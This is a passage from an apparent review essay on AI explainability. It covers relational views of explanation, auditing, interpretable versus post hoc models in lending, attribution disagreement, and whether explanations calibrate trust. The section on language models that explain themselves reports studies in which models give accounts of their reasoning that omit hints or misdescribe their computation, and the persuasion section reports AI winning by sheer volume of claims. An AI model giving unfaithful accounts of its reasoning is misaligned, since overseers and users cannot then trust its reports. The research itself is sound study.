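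Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the current explanation can answer the person's question. If it cannot, the chatbot says so, explains why the person's conclusion does not follow, and runs a different method on the model to answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise what they could not learn from an explanation.

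This is a narrow form of monitoring and scaffolding, aimed at a known kind of mistake. Together, the experiments give some evidence that it helps when an explainer detects and corrects a misreading, but little evidence that a chat window helps by itself.

The content of an explanation also matters. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) compared explanations of how a technical object works, what it is for, and both together. People who received the combined explanation were best at applying what they had learned, though they scored no better on comprehension. NIST's "how" and "why" may therefore work best together, even if it is useful to define them separately.

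### Auditing a conversation

Standards bodies and regulators have good reason to be wary of the relational view. An auditor who checks the loan formula in March can expect to find the same formula in April. If explainability depends on each conversation with each applicant, it is unclear what she should check, and a lender could pass with a cooperative applicant and fail with the next. Murray-Rust and colleagues concede part of this, writing that research centred on lived experience produces less precise and less measurable findings in exchange for a fuller picture.

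An auditor can measure parts of a conversation. *SimXAI* (2026), which compares two chatbots that explain a model's predictions about diabetes, counts people's correct answers, the turns they need for each one, and the times they have to repeat or rephrase a question. A regulator could run the same kind of test on a lender's helpline with a sample of applicants. The regulator would be certifying the service based on its performance with that sample.

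The auditor can also trace what the explainer said. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposes that a system keep a record of the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. If the lender's chatbot tells the applicant that she needs another 10 points, the record should lead back to her corrected file and the formula. Zhong adds that such a record does not establish that the explanation is faithful or that anyone understood it, so an auditor would need both the record and the test with real people.

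### Who does the work

The more serious objection is that a relation takes effort, and the affected person may have to supply most of it. Pythia helped only those who asked. Fichtel and colleagues found that people often had to put in extra effort before the chatbot could assess their understanding, and concluded that such chatbots benefit motivated people but not everyone. In the bicycle study, even participants who were paid and could earn a bonus made little use of the assistant. A refused applicant who works two jobs, or who is not fluent in the lender's language, is likely to use one even less. If the lender replaced its letter with an invitation to chat, the people who most needed an explanation might never get one.

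Coeckelbergh's argument offers part of a reply, since he holds that the decision-maker owes the answer and should find out what people want to know. The design of the explainer can also help. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues built points out a misreading that the person has not noticed, so she doesn't have to know what to ask. Under the relational view, a lender can still send everyone a letter giving the main reason, without waiting to be asked, and offer a conversation as well.

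Many affected people also have no continuing contact with the system. The applicant fills in one form and receives one letter, so she cannot come to understand the formula through daily use. The 2022 design paper's approach suits a voice assistant in the kitchen much better. People who do not know that a model scored them cannot start a conversation about it, so the relational view depends on someone first telling them that AI was used.

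Her relation with the lender, however, lasts as long as the refusal affects her, and Coeckelbergh locates the duty to answer in that relation. Other people can also maintain a relation with the lender on her behalf. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, thinks current methods of explaining AI neglect collective interests in favour of individual ones, and proposes a "public advocate" to bring those collective interests in. An advocate who spoke to the same lender every month could notice that it refuses people who have just moved house, a pattern no single applicant could see from her own letter.

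### A right to ask a second question

These replies point towards procedural duties. A regulator could leave "explainable" undefined and require a lender to answer follow-up questions. The rule would have to specify who answers, whether that person can see the applicant's file, how quickly they must reply, and how many rounds of questions the applicant gets. The applicant should also be able to send someone in her place. An auditor can check most of this from the correspondence.

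European law already has something close to this. Under Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people subject to certain automated decisions must "be able to express their point of view and to contest ...", as Esposito quotes it. A duty to publish information does not give them that chance to speak. But the right to state a view does not include a right to an answer, so an organisation could hear the applicant out and tell her nothing new.

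A lender could fulfill a process duty on paper by replying to every question within a week, even if the replies were useless. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the sociologist Etzioni, who wrote that transparency "has limited consequences when the choice is nil". If nobody at the lender can correct the record of a late payment, a second answer will help the applicant little more than the first.

### Whether it replaces the other definitions

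*Explainability Is Not a Feature* presents the relational view as an alternative to defining explainability as a property of models. The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because several definitions of explainability as a property already mention people. ISO's definition specifies "a given human audience", and a similar one by Arrieta and colleagues, which Esposito quotes, begins "Given an audience". A standards writer could fairly reply that the field has already made explainability relative to people.

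But an audience only has to receive an explanation. Under ISO's definition, the lender's first letter could be a complete success, because the applicant understood the reason and the reason was correct. The relational view adds her discovery of the mistake, her new question about the last 10 points, and the lender's obligation to answer it, none of which the definition covers.

Explanation as a relation still depends on properties of the system, and supporters of this view include them in their accounts. Murray-Rust and colleagues require that transparency be technically possible to produce. Coeckelbergh requires a system transparent enough for a human to explain. The chatbot that corrected people's misreadings could do so because it ran explanation methods on the model itself. Without something similar behind it, a conversation may be like David's, pleasant but impossible to check.

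Zhong notes that many traditions treat an explanation as both a process and a product, and this is the more sensible reading. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues share relational writers' complaint that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They propose better foundations, including methods for fitting explanations into the whole system in which people work. This technical programme is compatible with most of what relational writers ask for.

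A contract or law can therefore require that the lender's system be able to show how each entry in a file affected a score, which an engineer can test. It can also require that a person with access to the file answer the applicant when she writes back. With only the first requirement, the lender could work out that she needs one more year at her address, but nobody would have to tell her.

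## Whether an explanation must be true of the system's workings

An explanation can satisfy the person who receives it and still misdescribe the system. Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan because of late payments, but the lender writes to the applicant that her income was too low. The reason is clear, and she can't tell from the letter that it is false. Researchers would call this explanation unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the system did.

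Most principles call for intelligible explanations but include no test of whether those explanations match how the system works. The OECD presumably wants the information to be correct, but neither Principle 1.3 nor its rationale gives an auditor a way to check. Phillips and colleagues require explanations to be accurate but don't specify how accurate they must be.

Hardly anyone defends false explanations, but people disagree about how closely an explanation has to match the system, and whether a close match is possible for a model that nobody can follow. Esposito accepts explanations that use different information from the system's own, as long as the listener can respond to them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes the common practice in lending as using whichever model predicts best and analysing it afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin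 thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should stop doing this.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives only one explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

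A model that imitates another can also match its outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that relied partly on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that never uses race can produce scores that race helps to predict. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS works this way. If so, an explanation that cites race could match the scores closely and still be false about how COMPAS computed them.

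Other explanations give too little detail to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's label. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image affected each label, but not how the network used them.

Rudin's remedy is an interpretable model. She reports that three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, most COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. A judge can check the three rules and see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also leaves it out, but she suspects that many judges don't know this.

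Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for a second model that tries to reproduce every output, but not for all explanations. A short statement about one decision, such as "two late payments took 80 points off your score," can be true even though it leaves out income and address. Some tools also query the original model directly instead of building an imitation. Her argument does show that nobody should assume a post hoc explanation is faithful just because it sounds reasonable or predicts the right output.

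### What an interpretable model costs

The OECD's rationale and NIST's framework both warn that making a system easier to understand may make it less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a loan file. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again, which an interpretable model made easier.

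Pratama and Tseng's results point the other way. They trained several models on about 26,000 consumer loans and tested them on another 6,517, of which 1,422 had ended in default. The only simple model was logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs much as the loan formula does. The AUC in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

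| Model | AUC | Defaults missed | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 0.954 | 364 | 40 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 | 370 | 44 |
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 473 | 570 |

The simple model would have turned away 530 more people who went on to repay. For those people, accuracy matters more than a readable formula. But logistic regression is an old method, and Rudin objects to comparing decades-old interpretable models with the latest complex ones.

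A fairer comparison is with the generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results. For example, it can learn that a second late payment matters much more than a first, and a loan officer can see this on the curve. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories.

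Dimitriadis and colleagues then removed a region of the data from training and tested the models on it, as if a lender had started receiving an unfamiliar kind of applicant. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular complex model. This advantage is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain because two datasets account for more than half of the average.

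This additive model also includes a surface for every pair of inputs. With 40 inputs, that makes 780 surfaces, and few loan officers would look at them all. Some of the curves also bend sharply where there were no data to support them. A model can therefore be interpretable in form and still be too hard for people to understand. A sparser model would have fewer parts to inspect, but it may take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

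*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises earlier studies with similarly mixed results. In 16 drug-research tasks, complex models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable one was limited. A study of public policy found no direct trade-off. For data in tables, the loss is often small, but it can be large if the developer picks a crude model, and developers can only find out by building both kinds and comparing them. Images and language are different. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into deep learning models. Nobody has a model that is simple enough to follow on paper and can also hold a conversation, so people who want explanations from a chatbot have to get them some other way.

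### Dividing up a loan score

The most common post hoc tool in lending is feature attribution. It measures how much each input contributed to an applicant's score by comparing the applicant with a baseline. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 40,000, has half a late payment on record and has spent six years at the same address. The formula gives that person 500 + 80 − 20 + 60 = 620 points. The refused applicant has 510, so the tool divides a gap of 110 points among the inputs.

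| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Calculation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 × −40 | −60 |
| Years at address | 3 | 6 | −3 × 10 | −30 |
| Income in thousands | 30 | 40 | −10 × 2 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −110 |

The shares add up exactly because each late payment lowers the score by 40 points, whatever the applicant earns and wherever she lives, so the order in which the lender considers the inputs doesn't matter. The same is true of any linear model, where an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

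Even here, each factor's share of the gap depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Her late payments lower her score by 60 points compared with the average applicant and by 80 compared with someone who has none, and both statements are true. Suppose the lender compared her with people in her town, who also earn 40,000 on average but have 1.5 late payments and eight years at their address. Her late payments would then account for only 20 points of the gap, and her time at her address for 50. The main reason for her low score would change without any change to the formula or her file.

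With a more complex model, the division becomes open to dispute. Suppose the lender takes off another 30 points from anyone with both two or more late payments and less than five years at their address. The applicant now scores 480, and the gap is 140. The extra 30 points come from the combination. If the lender starts with the average applicant and changes the late payments first, the extra penalty appears only when it changes the address, so the address seems to account for 60 points of the gap. If it changes the address first, the late payments seem to account for 90.

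The usual solution comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. His method averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here it assigns 75 points to the late payments, 45 to the address and 20 to income. This is a reasonable convention, but a lender that attributed the whole penalty to the late payments would not be misreporting any calculation its software had made.

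Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. Each input requires a comparison for every combination of the others, and with 30 inputs that means more than 500 million combinations. SHAP, the best-known tool, therefore estimates the values from a sample. It also needs a method for leaving an input out, and usually fills the gap with values from other people's files. LIME, the main alternative, makes small changes to the applicant's file, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both tools list the inputs with a number beside each, but the numbers measure different things.

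### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They worried most when methods picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or disagreed on whether an input counted for or against someone. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and confirmed that disagreement was common. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up with 24 data scientists, participants either settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know how to settle it.

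Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the methods often compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. Comparing two tools is informative only if both explain the same output, group the inputs the same way and use the same baseline. A lender could check this, but an applicant who receives only the top two reasons could not.

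It is harder to excuse a single method that gives different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person. In their opening example, a model rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run gives the main reasons as the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another gives savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and her credit history. On one large credit dataset, with a neural network and a sample of 100 other people's files, two runs ranked different inputs first 42.9 percent of the time. On two smaller datasets the top input hardly ever changed, so a lender can't know how much its explanations vary without testing its own system.

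The obvious remedy, using a fixed summary of other people's files instead of a fresh sample, made the results much more consistent. But they often differed from the results Hwang and colleagues got with the full data, so consistent results can still be wrong.

Better sampling can't fix the problems caused by correlated inputs. Suppose that nearly everyone with a high income also has large savings. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a related effect, in which SHAP gave different attributions for different types of model that made the same predictions. This may not be a fault in SHAP, since two models can reach the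 same answer in different ways. But the attribution describes only one model, so a refused applicant would be wrong to read it as a fact about her finances.

The best evidence in favour of post hoc tools comes from the same industry. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes tests of tools from seven vendors, and several free ones, on four models of credit card lending. The researchers changed the inputs that each tool had identified as important and measured the effect on the model's predictions. With the best tools, the predictions moved more than when the researchers changed random inputs or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones. With the worst tools, predictions sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models, and no tool was best at every task.

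FinRegLab also found that tools agreed much more once the researchers grouped related inputs, for example by merging payments 30, 60 and 90 days late into "delinquency". Grouping loses detail, but the data can't support that detail anyway. When three methods gave conflicting accounts of how age affected credit risk, *XALIGN* (2026) recommended presenting the effect of age as uncertain rather than forcing a single explanation.

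### Language models that explain themselves

Few people want to read a list of attributions, so some developers have a language model write the reasons in prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked one of its letters. A 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the lending model estimated a 94 percent chance of default. According to the attributions, the size of the loan was by far the largest reason. The letter omitted it and gave the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the high risk, although according to the same attributions all three had lowered it.

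This was one letter from Phi-2, a small model far weaker than those of late 2026, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The model had instructions to use only the factors it received, but Pratama and Tseng suspect that it drew on general assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers and new ventures are risky. Because the letter reads well, a loan officer would find the mistake hard to notice.

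When a chatbot explains its own answer, there is no list of attributions to compare the explanation with. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a way to check a simple case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the answer. Another worked out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

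The answer was right and the explanation described a valid way to add, but not the one the network had used. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations and learned to do arithmetic by training on correct answers, with nothing in that process to connect the two. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports that the same table entry was active when the model worked out the years of citations and filled in spreadsheets, so the mechanism was a general one.

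Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, might do better, because they can use what they write. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

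*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably justifying an answer it had already settled on. GPT-4o mini did something like this on 13 percent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04 percent when it reasoned before answering. The two studies score the same Claude model very differently because they count different failures, and a model that rarely contradicts itself may still leave out what influenced its answer.

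These models are now old, and faithfulness may be improving. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it tested only one type of hint. There is also evidence that a model's private draft can be more faithful than the answer it shows, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in models that anyone can download. If a company shows its customers only the final answer, they may miss a reason that appears only in the draft.

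### Research on what happens inside models

The addition study belongs to a research field also called interpretability. Its researchers try to identify the parts of a trained network and work out what each does. They test their accounts by suppressing a part and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Their work is therefore one of the few ways to detect a fluent explanation that is false.

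*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a general-purpose addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers as positions on circles and appears to help the model answer questions such as which month comes six months after August.

Researchers also study single neurons, the smallest units of a network. Some have a clear function, such as detecting curves in image-recognition networks. Others respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label.

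Even a clear label for every one of a large model's millions of neurons would not explain a decision, because the labels would not show how the neurons worked together to produce it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

This sense of interpretability also differs from the one in most of the principles. NIST's definition concerns what an output means to its user, and the Council of Europe's extends to people without technical training. A complete map of a lender's neural network would satisfy neither definition if only a few dozen specialists could read it. It would help the applicant only indirectly, by letting a specialist check whether the reasons in her letter were true.

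### What a faithfulness requirement could look like

A regulator can rule out many false explanations without a map of the network. The simplest test is to change the input that the lender named and run the model again. If the lender tells an applicant that her late payments lowered her score, an auditor can set them to zero in a copy of her file and watch the score rise from 510 to 590. FinRegLab's tests apply the same idea to thousands of files.

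The test of changed inputs can reject the true reason for a decision. The lender's software described earlier checks first for two late payments and then for a low income, and it refuses an applicant with both at the first check. If the auditor raises her income, the software still refuses her, so the test correctly rejects income as the reason. But if he removes only her late payments, the software refuses her at the second check, so the test wrongly rejects the late payments too. He needs a record of which check the software ran when it refused her. A requirement should therefore include such records wherever the system has distinct steps, and use the test of changed inputs where it doesn't.

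For attributions, the rule could require the lender to name its comparison group, repeat the calculation, and give only the reasons that persist across the repeats. Hwang and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how much the explanations vary instead of presenting a single run as the answer. Repeating the calculation can be slow, since one of their runs, covering 9,000 people, took about 24 hours on a specialised chip. Grouping correlated inputs would also help.

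An explanation that is faithful to the model isn't always enough. In Pratama and Tseng's data, an earlier default had little direct effect on the best model's output, ranking 16th of 17 inputs. The model relied on a loan grade, which already took earlier defaults into account. A letter that said "your loan grade was low" would be true of the model but would leave out the reason that mattered. The lender should have to trace such a composite input back to what went into it.

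Pratama and Tseng propose automatically checking that a letter written by a language model names only factors the model received, gives the right direction for each, and includes the largest one. Their faulty letter would have failed all three checks. If a letter fails, the lender sends a fixed template with the correct reasons filled in. No comparable check exists for a chatbot's account of its own thinking, so a lender shouldn't use that account as a statement of reasons unless it has tested the claims separately.

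American rules already point in this direction. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stressed that lenders should validate the tools they use to explain complex models, though FinRegLab notes that it named no method or accuracy threshold. A regulator could go further by adopting one of Rudin's two proposals. The stricter would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. A lender that claimed to need its neural network would then have to publish how many good applicants it would refuse without it. If that number were close to zero, the lender would have little excuse for giving explanations that might be false.

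## Whether explanations help people trust AI systems to the right degree

The OECD links transparency to people's acceptance of AI and their trust in it. UNESCO expects transparency to foster trust, and NIST writes that it "increases confidence in the AI system" by helping people understand it. Researchers can test these predictions about people's behavior, and have run hundreds of experiments on how people use AI advice.

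More trust is not always better. If a model misjudges a third of applicants, loan officers should trust it less than a model that misjudges one in fifty. An explanation that made them equally confident in both would do harm.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, from trust, which is an attitude that users may or may not take towards it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines both in terms of a "contract", something specific that people expect of the system, such as predicting defaults correctly or treating men and women alike. A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and a person trusts it if she believes that it will and accepts the risk that it won't. A loan officer who relies on a score takes such a risk, because she may approve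 someone who defaults. If someone answers a quiz with nothing at stake, asking him whether he trusts the model doesn't measure trust in this sense.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the officer trusts a scoring system because its screens look professional. If the vendor swapped in a worse model and kept the screens, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. This suggests testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more closely their trust follows the change, the more of it was warranted.

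People often trust a system for reasons that would still hold if the system were wrong. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for estimating their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on the residents, who trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it and not a company.

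Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. To do this, a user needs to know more than the system's average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, and an explanation that shows it is much more reliable for some groups of people than for others. A user could then follow the model for the groups where it is reliable and ignore it for the rest. The model would be no more accurate, but the user could anticipate when it would be right. Explanations would be very valuable if they usually worked this way.

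They can also raise trust while making decisions worse. Suppose an officer has 100 applications to approve or refuse, and the model gives her the right advice on 80 of them. With only two options, she decides correctly whenever she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. These figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 66 |
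| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 20 | 14 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 4 |
| All advice accepted | 66 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 70 |

The explanations make the officer accept more advice, and she would probably report more trust if asked. But she makes four more mistakes, because she accepts ten more pieces of wrong advice and only six more pieces of right advice. An officer who accepted everything would overrely as much as possible and still be correct 80 times. Reducing overreliance and improving accuracy are therefore different goals, and a study can find that explanations achieve one but not the other.

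### Clear models and wrong advice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), an influential early study, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In a series of experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants could see how it weighted the features, while others saw only its prediction.

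People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes. In one case, the two-feature model valued an apartment at $1,190,000, which was $541,000 too high. The researchers suspected information overload, since people studying a model's weights have less attention left for what is odd about an apartment. This complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models, which relies partly on people being able to check them. Users who have to make one estimate after another may miss faults that an analyst with time to study the model may well find.

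Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used AI systems that were more accurate alone than either the people or the people and AI together. Anything that makes people agree with such a system will raise their accuracy, so an explanation that merely persuades them looks as good as one that informs them. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, who judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

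*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, found a milder version of this. Written explanations increased appropriate reliance, which combines accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

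### Explanations from a chatbot

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation makes explanations work better. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals, through one of four interfaces:

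- a dashboard
- a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions
- a similar chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own
- a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which accepted any question

The last two columns of the table cover cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. They give the average share of cases where the participant switched to the AI's right answer, or kept her own right answer when the AI was wrong.

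| Interface | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the AI | Took the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Comparing chatbot | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, but none made their decisions significantly more accurate. Participants became more willing to give up their own answers, including correct ones, and those who used the GPT-4 chatbot gave up correct answers most often. Chatbot users also spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for people who saw only the advice, yet they had the poorest grasp of which inputs mattered most to the AI.

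He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. In support of this, participants who thought they understood the AI better, or who trusted it more, tended to overrely on it. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but those differences were small and not statistically significant.

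Each participant saw ten applications and the AI was right on seven, so each had at most three chances to reject wrong advice, and the figures in the last column are rough. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer chatbot would probably describe the AI's reasons more accurately, but it might also be more convincing when the advice was wrong. The GPT-4 chatbot answered questions about the AI's advice, and people became more willing to follow that advice. Conversation need not have this effect. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot to correct misreadings of explanations, and it helped people recognise what they could not learn from an explanation.

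### Persuasion by volume

Research on political persuasion suggests one reason why. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The AI shifted their opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and could win cash prizes.

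The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers coached the debaters and limited one version of the AI to human length and speed. That version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

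Sounding confident does not seem to explain why the AI was more persuasive than the humans. It hedged less than they did but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. Fluency seems to matter because a language model can produce well-formed text instantly, and so can present more claims than a reader has time to check.

In experiments on explanations, the group that receives advice with an explanation usually also receives more text than the group that receives only the advice. If the first group accepts more of the advice, they may have learned something about the system, or they may just have read more claims in its favour. To separate these effects, a researcher could give the second group an equally long and fluent text that doesn't explain how the system reached its output, such as general remarks about credit.

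The comparison is limited because a loan officer can check claims against the applicant's file, while someone discussing immigration by text has little to check them against. The persuasive effect also fell over time, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That would not protect a loan applicant, since the officer acts on the advice within minutes.

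### What the pooled studies measured

Reviews that combine many experiments seem to disagree about explanations, largely because they measure different outcomes. Atf and Lewis looked at trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) looked at how well people chose between set options. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

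| Review | Evidence | Outcome | Result for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | 90 studies | Trust, mostly from questionnaires | Correlation of about 0.20 with explainability |
| Haag | 27 articles | Performance with explained advice, compared with advice alone | Gain of 0.09 standard deviations |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | Performance of people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | No significant difference |
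| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | Performance of people with generative AI, compared with people alone | Larger gains in studies with explanations |

Explainability does correlate with trust, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.20 means that it accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The questionnaires also don't measure whether the systems people trusted deserved that trust.

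Haag comes closest to isolating the effect of an explanation, because both groups in his comparison received AI advice. The overall gain he found, 0.09 standard deviations, would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This may be an overestimate, because studies with a high risk of bias reported a gain of 0.28, while those with a low risk reported 0.05, which was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. He also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

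In both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Two tasks from one experiment suggest why. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, trusting an AI to the right degree depends heavily on the user's own skill, which an explanation of the model may do little to improve.

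The 2026 result looks more favourable to explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory. Studies that included explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. The comparison is also with people who had no AI, so it can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the AI's advice.

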